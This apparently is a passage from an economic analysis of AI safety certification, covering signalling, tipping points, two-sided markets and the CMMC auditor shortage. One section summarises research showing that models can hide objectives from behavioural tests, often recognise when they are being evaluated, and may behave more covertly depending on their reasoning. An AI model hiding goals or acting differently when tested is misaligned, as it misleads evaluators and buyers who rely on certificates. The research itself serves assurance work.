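| 100% | 92% | 386,000 | 147,000 |

The buyer gets most of its benefit by the time half the vendors apply, because it needs only one good alternative. The pressure on vendors grows fastest when most have already applied, because buyers think worse and worse of those that remain uncertified. These inferences produce the complementary adoption described in the previous section. If certification costs $200,000 and a vendor that is sure to pass has one such customer, certifying pays only when more than about 41% of vendors apply.

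Vendors can also have a strong incentive to seek certification when q is low. If every vendor applied to the lax scheme, 87% of the uncertified agents would be unsafe, and a buyer would pay $274,000 more for a certified one. This premium is higher than the strict scheme's at half participation, even though the lax certificate protects the buyer much less. High uptake is therefore poor evidence of a scheme's quality.

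Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) gives a stronger result about silence. In its example, a seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may stay silent or be vague, but can't lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. A buyer who hears nothing should assume that the box is empty. The seller expects this and so discloses the true number.

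With many sellers, disclosure spreads from the best seller down, which economists call unravelling. Suppose five vendors sell agents with expected losses to a buyer of 0, 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 and 400,000 dollars. If all are silent, buyers expect the average, 200,000, so the safest vendor gains by proving its quality. The average for the silent vendors then rises to 250,000, and the next safest gains by disclosing too. If proof is free, this continues until only the worst vendor is left, with nothing to gain by disclosing. If proof costs 60,000 dollars, disclosure stops when two vendors are left, because buyers then expect a loss of 350,000 and the better of the two would gain only 50,000 by disclosing.

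Unravelling, unlike the adoption game, needs no critical mass, because the best vendor wants to disclose even if nobody else does. But its conditions are hard to meet. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) showed that buyers treat withheld information with extreme scepticism if communication is free and they can detect that the seller is withholding something. A bank that has never heard of a certificate won't notice that it is missing. Certification also costs money, and a certificate usually shows only that a system passed, so even an excellent vendor can't prove exactly how good it is.

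Real buyers also seem to be less suspicious than the theory assumes. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Buyers may be more likely to notice when a familiar label is missing. The US Department of Agriculture's *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* suggests that shoppers who see one can of tuna labelled "dolphin friendly" will assume that an unlabelled can beside it is not.

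### Who applies

The figures so far assume that applicants are a random sample of vendors. But vendors usually know something about their own products, and one with an unsafe agent may not bother to apply. If all the safe vendors applied to the strict scheme and no unsafe ones did, every certified agent would be safe, and q would rise to 1 without any improvement in the test. An uncertified agent would be unsafe 93% of the time, so a certificate would add about 419,000 dollars to what a buyer would pay. A strict test helps deter unsafe vendors from applying, as well as catching unsafe systems. An unsafe vendor would have a 10% chance of getting the certificate, worth about 42,000 dollars on average, and would stay away if applying cost more than that. Under the lax scheme its chance would be 50%, and applying would have to cost more than 209,000 dollars to deter it.

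Selection can also go the other way if vendors with doubtful products are the most eager to get a badge. If 60% of the applicants to the strict scheme were unsafe, 14% of certified agents would also be unsafe, and q would be only 0.66. To calculate what a certificate is worth, a buyer therefore needs the test's pass rate and some idea of who took the test and why others did not.

Assuming that uncertified vendors are unsafe can also be unfair. When everyone applies to the strict scheme, 30 of the 390 uncertified vendors are safe but were failed by mistake, and buyers may refuse to deal with any of the 390. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that certification can cause the uncertified part of a market to collapse, which can leave welfare quite low.

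### Several labels of unknown strictness

Buyers may not know how hard a standard is to meet. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011) studied this problem in *Label Confusion*, with environmental labels in mind. In their simplest example, a product's quality and a label's standard are each equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Only the firm knows these values. Before seeing a label, the buyer expects a quality of 0.5. If the buyer knew the standard, a label would raise this estimate to 0.75 on average. When the standard is unknown, the label raises it to only 0.67, because the buyer also infers that the standard is probably easy.

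Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he wouldn't join a club that would have him as a member. It hurts firms with bad reputations most, since a buyer who sees a label on a seemingly poor product will doubt the label. But these firms would benefit most from an informative label. An unknown AI vendor with an unfamiliar certificate could have the same problem.

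When buyers can't tell the standards apart, adding more labels makes each one less informative, because a label proves only that the product met the easiest standard. With n labels, the example gives an expected quality of (n + 3)/(2(n + 2)) for a labelled product and 1/(n + 2) for an unlabelled one. These are 0.58 and 0.17 with four labels, and 0.52 and 0.05 with twenty. With many labels, buyers learn almost nothing from seeing one but expect very low quality from a product without one, so firms may feel forced to pay for a label.

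This also widens the range in which adoption depends on expectations. A single label could be used widely or not at all if it costs between 0.17 and 0.33, measured in the same units as quality. With four labels, the range is 0.08 to 0.42. Harbaugh and colleagues suggest making one label focal, so that buyers expect every firm that can get it to have it. Firms could then rely on that label even if another standard were stricter.

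Their model fits shoppers better than professional buyers, as they acknowledge. A bank's security team can read a standard and ask for the audit report. *But What Does it Mean?* (Heyes, Kapur and colleagues, 2018) models buyers who can make an effort to learn what competing labels mean. That effort costs money, so if a bank has to study six AI certificates, each one has to save it a lot of vetting to be worth the trouble.

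### What a certifier wants buyers to know

A certifier may profit most by revealing less than it knows about quality. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard. It can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

This can happen in an extreme version of the refund example, where a certifier passes every safe agent and 90% of unsafe ones. A certificate reduces the bank's risk only from 40% to 37.5%, which is worth about 11,000 dollars and gives a q of 0.06. But if every vendor applies, only unsafe agents fail, so buyers can infer that any agent without a certificate is unsafe. They would pay 281,000 dollars more for a certified agent than for an uncertified one. The certifier could charge vendors nearly that much, and vendors would pay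 it mostly to avoid suspicion that the scheme itself created.

Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. The result on label confusion differs because Harbaugh and colleagues assume that buyers don't know what each label means. When buyers in their model know the standards, adding labels makes labelling highly informative. Competition between AI certifiers is therefore likely to help only if buyers can compare the certifiers' tests and pass rates.

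In a related model, *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that sellers have more reason to supply good products with a certifier than without one, but less than if buyers could see quality directly. Publishing detailed results would bring buyers closer to seeing it themselves. *Coarse Grades* contrasts the voluntary US Energy Star label, which shows only that an appliance met a standard, with the mandatory EnergyGuide label, which gives its actual energy use. Certifiers that issue pass/fail labels typically keep the exact test results confidential.

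Vendors may also prefer some vagueness, so the companies paying for a scheme may not all want a high q. In *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025), two sellers with equally good and accurately certified products compete on price until neither makes a profit. If the certifier sometimes errs, one seller may appear better and be able to charge more.

### What current AI evaluations can establish about q

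Calculating q requires an estimate of f, the share of unsafe systems that pass, and f can differ greatly between the claims on a single certificate. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of a model's behaviour can show that a capability is present or set bounds on bias and robustness, but cannot show that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as one that never had it. For such models, f equals s, so q for that claim is 0. A certificate for the refund agent could therefore be good evidence that it resists a known set of tricks but no evidence about hidden objectives.

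Examining a model's internal workings might help. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of its deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But under current rules, independent verifiers don't have access to a model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu also describe an exercise in which teams searched for a hidden objective, and the teams with tools for studying the model's internals did much better than a team without access to its data. Planting a flaw and seeing who finds it is one practical way to estimate f, although flaws that arise by accident may be harder to spot.

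Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of safety tests and other evaluations from records of ordinary use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest. The benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it notices unprompted and behaves better as a result.

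The evidence on that second step is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Apollo Research found that suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, while adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on their answers. More realistic tests may not solve the problem. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the relevant risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use, so the task alone could reasonably lead a model to suspect it is being tested.

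Vendors can also learn to pass a test without becoming safer. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study platforms that must keep a published harm score below a limit. A platform can lower its score by rewording a harmful post so that the scoring system rates it as mild. In one of their artificial examples, a platform could show only harmful content and still meet a limit of 0.20. Giving every version of a post the score of its highest-scoring version would guarantee that at most 23.5% of what the platform shows is harmful. A verifier of AI agents could similarly test many wordings of each attack and count the worst result, but this would cover only the variations the verifier had thought of.

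Verifiers also need time and access. The nonprofit SecureBio got four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such tests, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Evaluators told NPR that results can be hard to extend beyond the settings they test. One evaluator, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, also saw strong evidence that current AIs aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies and judge that the top two aren't yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They also warn that parts of an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, so q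 can fall after certification even if the verifier stays just as strict.

A scheme can do harm if buyers overestimate q. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a critique of the EU's cybersecurity certification of products, argues that a safety mark with no connection to actual safety is worse than none, because it shifts risk to the buyers and integrators least able to see it. The bank whose security team can do the strict scheme's work for 60,000 dollars might drop that work because it trusts a worthless certificate. It would then save 60,000 dollars but lose protection worth 150,000, leaving it 90,000 dollars worse off.

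## Threshold conditions for operators, integrators, verifiers and auditors

In the adoption game, companies waited for others like themselves to adopt. In a real scheme, operators and integrators also wait for each other, and both depend on a verifier and auditors that can stay in business. Any one of these four parties can cause a scheme to fail.

### The chicken-and-egg problem

A market is two-sided when two groups benefit from dealing with each other through a common platform. Rochet and Tirole (2002), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, use payment cards as their main example. Shoppers want a card only if the shops they use accept it, and shops gain from accepting it only if many shoppers carry it. The card company therefore has to recruit both sides, although neither has much reason to join first. In a certification scheme, the two sides are operators and integrators.

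The owner of such a platform has to decide how much to charge in total and how to divide the charges between the two sides. Video game console makers treated players as a loss leader and made their money from game developers, while operating system sellers did the opposite. The division matters because people on one side ignore how their choice benefits the other. For example, a vendor deciding whether to certify doesn't count the vetting that its certificate would save a bank. In contrast, someone buying a razor considers the price of blades because they will pay for both.

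In Rochet and Tirole's basic model, a transaction takes place only if both the buyer and the seller find their own fee worth paying. For any given total fee, the most profitable division between the two sides is the one that maximizes the number of transactions. This often means charging them different amounts, though it doesn't always mean charging one side nothing.

Platforms can also charge by usage. *Chicken & Egg* (Caillaud and Jullien, 2003) models competing intermediaries that can do this and can set different prices for different users. Vendors seeking certification, by contrast, usually pay before they know whether any buyer will care. A verifier could reduce the risk for early adopters by charging only when the certificate wins a contract, but it would then have a strong incentive to pass every applicant.

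Many shops accept several payment cards, which Rochet and Tirole call multihoming. They find that multihoming on one side of a market makes platforms compete harder on price for the other side. If integrators similarly accepted any of several AI certificates, an operator would need only one, and the schemes would compete for operators by charging less, or possibly by testing less.

### One condition for each party

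An operator joins if the premium it expects from integrators exceeds its cost of compliance:

P(y, q) > c

The premium P is the extra income the certificate brings through contracts or higher prices. It depends on y, the share of integrators that ask for the certificate, and on q, the scheme's quality. The cost c includes the verifier's and auditor's fees, staff time and repairs, minus what the operator saves by having fewer accidents.

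An integrator asks for certificates if their value to it exceeds the cost of checking them and of choosing from fewer suppliers:

V(x, q) > k + s

Here x is the share of operators that hold a certificate, not the share that apply for one. Checking, k, includes reading audit reports and confirming their scope. The loss from a narrower choice, s, might be a higher price or a less suitable product, and it should shrink as more operators become certified.

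The integrator's condition leaves out what its request costs the operator, so integrators may ask for certificates too widely. This seems to have happened with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a US Department of Defense programme for checking its contractors' cybersecurity. According to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, large contractors have increasingly required small subcontractors to meet a demanding CMMC level, even when the subcontractors' current work doesn't involve the sensitive information that level protects. The large contractors weren't sure whether they might share such information later, and they didn't bear most of the cost of requiring certification as a precaution.

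A verifier needs fees that cover its tests and the cost of keeping them up to date. If it issues n certificates a year, charges a fee f for each, spends t on each set of tests and has fixed costs F, the condition is

n(f − t) ≥ F

A verifier that earns enough to run its tests but not to update them could stay in business for a while, though q would fall as new attacks appeared.

In *Growth and Sustainability of Managed Security Services Networks*, Gupta and Zhdanov found a similar minimum size for networks of firms that share security services. These networks need an initial investment to get past a stage at which growth stalls, and while they are small, firms may have better reasons to join a for-profit provider than a consortium. They also simulated up to 20 firms pooling records of network traffic, and a program trained on the larger pools misclassified fewer attacks. A verifier that has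 tested more agents may also know more attacks to look for, in which case q would rise with n.

Auditors have to satisfy two limits at once. Each firm needs enough audits to cover its fixed costs, and the firms together need enough capacity to audit everyone carefully. If K firms share n audits, and each firm has fixed costs G, a margin m per audit and a limit of L careful audits a year, then

G/m ≤ n/K ≤ L

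With too many firms, some will go out of business. With too few, either operators wait or auditors rush.

### A market of 1,000 operators

An invented market shows how the conditions interact. It has 1,000 operators, and a certificate would earn each of them $100,000 a year if the scheme were perfect and every integrator asked for it. The premium falls in proportion to both y and q, so in thousands of dollars it is 100qy. Compliance costs range evenly from 20 to 60, and operators with costs below the premium join. Their share is

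x = (100qy − 20)/40 = 2.5qy − 0.5

An integrator gains 50qx from asking for certificates, and its costs of checking and of a narrower choice range evenly from 10 to 30. The share that asks is

y = (50qx − 10)/20 = 2.5qx − 0.5

A negative result means that nobody joins, and a result above 1 means that everybody does.

These equations simplify the integrators' side in two ways that partly offset each other. Integrators probably benefit more at low adoption than the straight line implies, since one good certified alternative may be all they need. But using only certified operators costs integrators more when few are certified, and the equations hold that cost constant. The equation for operators assumes that integrators know how good the scheme is. If they don't, operators may earn a high premium from a lax scheme.

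At the tipping point, both equations hold and x = y = 0.5/(2.5q − 1). This is 33% if the scheme is perfect (q = 1), 50% at q = 0.8 and 100% at q = 0.6. Below q = 0.6, even full adoption can't last. If everyone were in a scheme with q = 0.5, a quarter of the operators would leave because the premium didn't cover their costs, and the rest would leave within a few rounds.

The table traces two launches at q = 0.8. In each round, operators respond to the number of integrators asking, and integrators then respond to the number of certified operators.

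| | Strong launch | Weak launch |
|---|---|---|
| Integrators asking at the start | 60% | 40% |
| Operators that certify | 70% | 30% |
| Integrators that then ask | 90% | 10% |
| Operators that then certify | 100% | 0% |
| Integrators that then ask | 100% | 0% |

The launches differ by only 20 percentage points at the start, but one ends with everyone in the scheme and the other with nobody.

ten Kate and Niels (2024), in *Critical Mass and Mature Equilibria for Two-Sided Platforms*, give a general condition for this kind of instability. They multiply the strength of each side's effect on the other to get what they call the round-trip externality, and a critical mass exists only if this exceeds 1. In the example at q = 0.8, one more percentage point of integrators brings in two points of operators, who bring in four points of integrators, so the round trip has a strength of 4. One side's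 response can be weak if the other's is strong enough, but each side has to attract the other. A strong round trip isn't sufficient, however. In this market its strength is (2.5q)², which exceeds 1 for any q above 0.4, but between 0.4 and 0.6 the tipping point would be above 100% and so out of reach.

The number of operators a scheme needs may depend on how many integrators it already has. Evans and Schmalensee (2010) argue in *Failure to Launch* that platforms generally need enough members on both sides to launch. They describe critical mass as a frontier, the set of combinations of membership on the two sides from which the platform can grow. Ten Kate and Niels prefer to use "critical mass" for the single unstable equilibrium, because finding the frontier requires knowing how fast each side reacts.

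The disagreement is partly about definitions, but how fast each side adjusts matters in practice. If both sides in the example adjust gradually at the same speed, the scheme grows whenever the two percentages add up to more than 100, as with 35% of operators and 70% of integrators. If operators react much faster, only the integrators' share matters, and it has to exceed 50%. A certificate that lasts a year slows operators' exit and gives integrators time to start asking for certification.

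The division of costs between the sides also changes the tipping point. Suppose each operator spent $5,000 more on a clear summary of its audit, which saved each integrator $5,000 in checking. At q = 0.8, the tipping point would fall from 50% to 37.5% of operators and stay at 50% of integrators. This happens because integrators' costs vary less than operators' costs, so the same $5,000 affects the decisions of a larger share of integrators. The result gives some support to the usual arrangement, in which vendors bear most of the cost, although with different numbers the opposite arrangement could work better.

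### The verifier's break-even and the auditors' ceiling

Suppose the verifier has fixed costs of $600,000 a year and charges each operator $2,000 on top of the cost of running the tests. It breaks even at 300 certificates, or 30% of the market. That is below the tipping point at q = 0.8, so the verifier would be profitable once adoption had tipped. Until it reached 300 certificates, somebody would have to cover its losses, which would be $400,000 a year at 100 certificates.

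One remedy would be to raise the fee. At $4,000, the verifier would need only 150 certificates, and the extra cost to operators would raise the tipping point slightly, to about 52% of operators and 53% of integrators.

A shortage of auditors is harder to fix. Suppose an audit firm has fixed costs of $1 million a year, earns a margin of $10,000 on each audit and can do at most 150 careful audits a year. It needs 100 audits a year to break even. If each certified operator is audited once a year, 500 certified operators would need at least four audit firms and could support at most five. If all 1,000 operators were certified, they would need at least seven firms and could support at most ten.

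If there are only three firms, they can certify at most 450 operators, or 45% of the market, which is below the tipping point at q = 0.8. Even if every integrator asked for certificates at the start and every operator wanted one, 550 operators could not get an audit. With 45% certified, only 40% of integrators would keep asking for certificates. Only 30% of operators would then find it worth renewing, and the scheme would collapse as it did after the weak launch.

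A fourth audit firm would raise the share of operators that can be certified to 60%. At that level, 70% of integrators would ask for a certificate and 90% of operators would want one, so all 600 audit places would stay filled, with 300 operators waiting. Each firm would make a profit of $500,000 a year, which should attract more firms. But the fourth firm would have to hire and train people before this demand existed. If the four firms shared only 300 audits at first, each would lose $250,000 a year.

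The three firms could instead take on 200 audits each and certify 60% of operators. But if rushing reduced q to 0.65, the tipping point would rise to 80% and the scheme would still collapse. Better checks lower the tipping point, as the table shows.

| Quality q | Tipping point | Certificates needed | Audit firms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 33% | about 333 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 400 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 500 | 4 |
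| 0.7 | 67% | about 667 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 1,000 | 7 |

Three firms would be enough if q were 0.9, but better audits may take longer. If the extra work reduced each firm's limit from 150 to 120, the three firms could certify only 360 operators and would again fall short.

These figures assume that every operator needs an audit each year. If certificates lasted three years, three firms could eventually keep the whole market certified, although they could certify only 450 operators in the first year. Auditors would also earn less, since a fully certified market would need only about 333 audits a year, enough to support three firms. Integrators would rely on older evidence, which is a serious drawback for AI systems that change every few weeks.

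### Assessor capacity in the Pentagon's programme

The same problem arose on a much larger scale with CMMC. The programme isn't voluntary in the usual sense, because contractors that handle sensitive information already have to meet the underlying security requirements, but it depends on a similar set of parties. Contractors are the operators, the department and its largest contractors are the integrators, and accredited assessment firms are both auditors and verifiers.

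For years the department mostly accepted contractors' own reports that they complied. CSIS notes that the department's inspector general reviewed 10 research contractors in 2022 and found all of them violating the requirements. The department planned to start requiring outside assessments in November 2026 for many contracts that involve sensitive information.

CSIS reports that the programme had 92 approved assessment firms and 633 certified assessors by late 2025. ITPro's *CMMC phase 2 is suspended. The liability it created for MSPs isn't* reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, compared about 100 firms with roughly 100,000 companies that needed an assessment. That is about 1,000 companies per firm. Because a certificate lasts three years, each firm would have had to complete about 333 assessments a year. Each of the 633 assessors would have had to complete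 about one a week, even if every assessor worked alone.

In March 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the Defense Department for not documenting what it would do if there were too few private assessors (*Defense Contractor Cybersecurity*, 2026). Officials replied that leaders could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose. Waivers avoid the limit on assessor capacity by admitting companies without an outside assessment.

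New assessment firms can't enter quickly, either. The DoD Inspector General describes 12 requirements that a firm must complete before carrying out these assessments. These requirements raise the fixed cost of entry, but weak vetting of auditors puts their clients at risk. In *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*, the law firm Wiley warns that a contractor relying on an inadequately authorised assessor could be accused of false certification. Operators would presumably pay less for a certificate that carried this risk.

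In July 2026, the department suspended the requirement for outside assessments, mainly because of its perceived effect on small businesses. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reported that in September the department told contracting officers to remove the requirement from existing contracts as well as open solicitations. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems.

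Judging by the cost estimates, cheaper audits alone might not have helped much. CSIS cites a department estimate that a small company's first outside assessment would cost about $102,000, including about $31,000 for the assessment firm. The rest was mainly the contractor's own preparation and staff time. This estimate assumes that the company already meets the security requirements. The Small Business Administration counted more of the costs and put the total at up to about $594,000. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, but together they suggest that the assessor's fee is only about 5% of what a badly prepared company would spend.

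### Finding the binding condition

The binding condition is the one that, if relaxed alone, would allow more operators to certify. Suppose that in the invented market q is 0.8, 60% of integrators ask for certificates and there are three audit firms. At that level of demand, 700 operators want a certificate, but the auditors can handle only 450. Paying more operators to apply would only lengthen the queue. With five audit firms, capacity would be 750 and operators' willingness to certify would become the limit. A sponsor would then do better to persuade more integrators to ask for certificates, or to reduce operators' costs.

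In a real market, several signs can help identify the binding condition.

| What an observer sees | What is probably holding adoption back |
|---|---|
| Operators wait months for an audit, and audit prices rise | Too few auditors |
| Auditors have free time, and few operators apply although contracts mention the certificate | Compliance costs that exceed the premium |
| Many operators are certified, but few contracts mention the certificate | Integrators that gain too little from asking |
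| Operators keep applying, but the verifier loses money or stops updating its tests | Fees that are too low for the number of certificates |

The signs can be ambiguous, as CMMC shows. Davies blamed a shortage of assessment firms, but Summit 7, a cybersecurity vendor, argued that there were enough assessors and that contractors weren't ready. Its *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready* (2026) counted 1,717 certificates in July 2026, 279 of them from the previous month, and conservatively estimated that there should have been more than 2,900. Summit 7 has an interest in telling contractors to prepare, but spare capacity among assessors would be hard to explain if they were the immediate limit.

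Both sides may have been right, but about different dates. In mid-2026, many contractors could still assess themselves, so those with high costs had little reason to hurry. But if assessors had issued all 2,900 certificates in the eight months after the rollout began, certifying 100,000 companies at that rate would have taken about 23 years. Assessors could have been short of work in July and overwhelmed after November, when the outside assessments were due to become compulsory. A sponsor needs to know which condition will limit adoption at the level it is aiming for, as well as which one limits it now.

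The number of firms can also be a misleading measure of capacity. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, but said that independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it. Some of the others may be unable to act as auditors because they check their own systems or those of companies they advise. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent challenges for frontier AI auditing is to increase the number of providers quickly without lowering quality.

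### Testing whether adoption would sustain itself

Adoption sustains itself if all four conditions hold without temporary support. Ten Kate and Niels argue that a scheme's owner needs to know whether it is viable at prices that cover costs. Almost any scheme can look promising at low prices. They describe a subsidy as lowering the critical mass to the platform's current size, rather than growing the platform to reach it, and the critical mass goes back up when the subsidy ends.

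If a sponsor pays $10,000 of each operator's annual costs in the invented market, with q still at 0.8, the tipping point falls to about 42% of operators and 33% of integrators. The weak launch, with 40% of integrators asking, now succeeds. It brings in 55% of operators, then 60% of integrators, then 95% of operators and finally everyone else. The sponsor can then stop paying, because the premium is $80,000 and no operator's costs exceed $60,000.

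Ending the subsidy too early would waste the money spent on it, and this can happen even when adoption on one side has passed the unsubsidised tipping point. If 55% of operators have certified but only 40% of integrators ask for certification, operators are above that point. Without the subsidy, however, only 30% of operators would have a reason to renew, and the scheme would collapse unless enough integrators began asking for certification before the other operators left.

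A scheme with a q of only 0.5 can also keep all 1,000 operators certified, with 75% of integrators asking for certificates, if its sponsor pays each operator $25,000 a year. The number of certificates doesn't distinguish this scheme from the better one, but its premium is only $37,500, and just 44% of operators have full costs below that. If the sponsor stopped paying, the other 56% would leave, only 5% of integrators would keep asking, and the remaining operators would soon leave too.

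This comparison suggests a test a sponsor can run before withdrawing support. The sponsor would estimate how many operators would still gain from adopting the standard at today's level of demand if they paid their full costs, and how many integrators would still ask for the standard if any temporary purchasing promises expired. It would then check whether fees alone cover the verifier's and auditors' costs. A small fall in adoption doesn't have to lead to collapse if both operators and integrators stay above the tipping point, so the sponsor also has to work out how each group would respond to losses in the other.

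A sponsor could get better evidence by ending support for a random group of operators when their certificates come up for renewal. If 44% renewed, the sponsor would learn that most operators didn't find the certificate worth its full price. If nearly all renewed, the result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a small group can leave without affecting what integrators do, and so the trial measures only the first round of departures. The trial also doesn't cover auditors and verifiers, whose fees would need a separate trial.

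The suspension of CMMC's outside assessments provided a partial test of this kind. The technology company Kiteworks surveyed 273 defence contractors in the days after the announcement and found that 62% were continuing to install technical controls as planned, as reported in MeriTalk's *Report Finds Defense Contractors Unprepared for CMMC Compliance*. But 49% had moved CMMC budgets to other priorities, although many of these were still forms of compliance, such as better audit logs.

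This isn't strong evidence that adoption would survive. The security requirements still applied, contractors could still face penalties for falsely claiming to meet them, and the assessments might return. A few days is also too short to show whether companies will pay for their next assessment. It would be more informative to know how many still pay for an outside assessment a year later, especially among contractors whose customers no longer ask for one.

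### What would need measuring

A scheme's owner can learn how people react to small changes near the current level of adoption. Ten Kate and Niels point out that this doesn't reveal how far away the critical mass is, or whether one exists. For instance, when 5% of operators are certified, the owner needs to know what the rest would do if half of all integrators asked for certification, which nobody has yet observed. The owner would have to combine several kinds of evidence to estimate this.

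| Quantity | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Spread of operators' compliance costs | Gap assessments and quotes, including those of operators that decided not to certify |
| Premium for a certificate | Prices and contracts won by similar certified and uncertified operators |
| Share of integrators that ask | Contracts and tender documents, rather than statements of intent |
| Value and cost to integrators | Hours of vetting saved, losses avoided, and the number and price of bids when a certificate is required |
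| Quality q | Planted flaws and later incidents in certified systems |
| Auditors' capacity | Repeat audits that show how many errors firms make at different workloads |
| Speed of each side's response | Renewal dates, contract lengths and the time needed to train an auditor |

Researchers have estimated some of these quantities in other two-sided markets. Drivers want electric cars more when there are chargers nearby, and companies build chargers where there are electric cars. Li, Tong and colleagues (2017), in *The Market for Electric Vehicles*, used quarterly data from 353 US metropolitan areas and found effects in both directions. Zhou and Li (2018), in *Technology Adoption and Critical Mass*, estimated that more than half of the metropolitan areas they studied faced critical-mass constraints. They found that subsidies could be much more effective if aimed at those areas.

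Break-even points for suppliers are also measurable. Shriver studied E85, a mostly ethanol fuel that only some vehicles can use. The first retailer to offer it in an area needed about 300 compatible vehicles nearby to make a profit. An audit firm considering a new AI standard would need a comparable estimate of how many clients it needs to break even.

AI certification will be harder to study than cars and fuel. Electric-car researchers could compare hundreds of local markets with different numbers of chargers, but an AI vendor often sells the same product everywhere. The closest equivalent may be to compare industries, since banks, for example, might start asking for a certificate several years before hospitals do. However, there are far fewer industries than local markets, and they differ in many other ways.

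If an owner can measure only one quantity well, q may be the best choice. In the invented market, where the true value of q is 0.8, an error of 0.1 in either direction changes the estimated tipping point from 50% to 40% or 67%, and the estimated number of audit firms needed from four to three or five. Underestimating every operator's costs by $2,000 would shift the estimated tipping point by only two or three percentage points.

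## Which adopters must move first and what can move them

A sponsor that can persuade only a few companies to adopt a standard should choose those most likely to bring in the rest. In the invented market of 1,000 operators, it made no difference which ones joined. In a real market, a leading AI developer's certificate may change what buyers expect of every vendor, while an unknown vendor's certificate changes very little.

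### The smallest group that can tip the rest

Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther came to this problem through airline security. In 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) recounts that terrorists in Malta, where security was minimal, had checked in the bag carrying the bomb, and that nobody inspected it when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London.

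An airline that screens its own bags can still receive a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. Suppose that each of two airlines has a 10% chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane and a 20% chance of receiving one from the other, and that an explosion costs it $100 million (these numbers are invented). Screening its own bags saves an airline $10 million if the other airline screens too. If the other doesn't, screening saves $8 million, because a fifth of the time a bomb from the other airline would have destroyed the plane anyway. If screening costs $9 million, each airline will screen only if the other does.

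Heal and Kunreuther (2006), in *Supermodularity and Tipping*, generalised this to any game with increasing differences, the formal name for complementary adoption. They define a tipping set as a group whose adoption makes adoption the best choice for everyone else. Such a group always exists if universal adoption and no adoption are both equilibria, because a company's gain from adopting is then negative when nobody else has adopted and positive when everybody else has, so it must turn positive at some point as more companies adopt.

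Finding the smallest tipping set could mean checking every order in which companies might adopt. The search is simpler if each company's adoption raises the gain from joining equally for all the others, regardless of who else has adopted. The sponsor can then rank companies by this influence and add them to the set, starting with the most influential, until the rest would gain by joining.

Suppose that five companies have influences of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and that any of them would lose 9.5 by adopting alone.

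| Company | Influence on each other company | Gain from adopting alone | Gain when A, B and C adopt (for D and E, from joining them) | Gain when all five adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −9.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | −9.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | −9.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 2 | −9.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| E | 1 | −9.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

A, B and C have a combined influence of 12, which exceeds the 9.5 needed for D and E to follow. A and B alone have only 9. The three with the least influence, C, D and E, have only 6 combined, so A and B would still lose 3.5 by joining them. Some other trios would work, such as A, B and E, but without A, all four of the others must move first.

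Once all five have adopted, each wants to stay. But A gains least, because it is the only company that doesn't benefit from A's influence. If its costs rose by more than 0.5, it would leave, and all the others would then lose money. So the company whose adoption matters most to a standard may have the weakest reason to keep it.

In their 2004 model, Heal and Kunreuther found that the smallest tipping set is also the cheapest. The same is true here. A, B and C would lose a total of 4.5 while waiting for D and E, whereas A, B and E would lose 8.5 while waiting for C and D.

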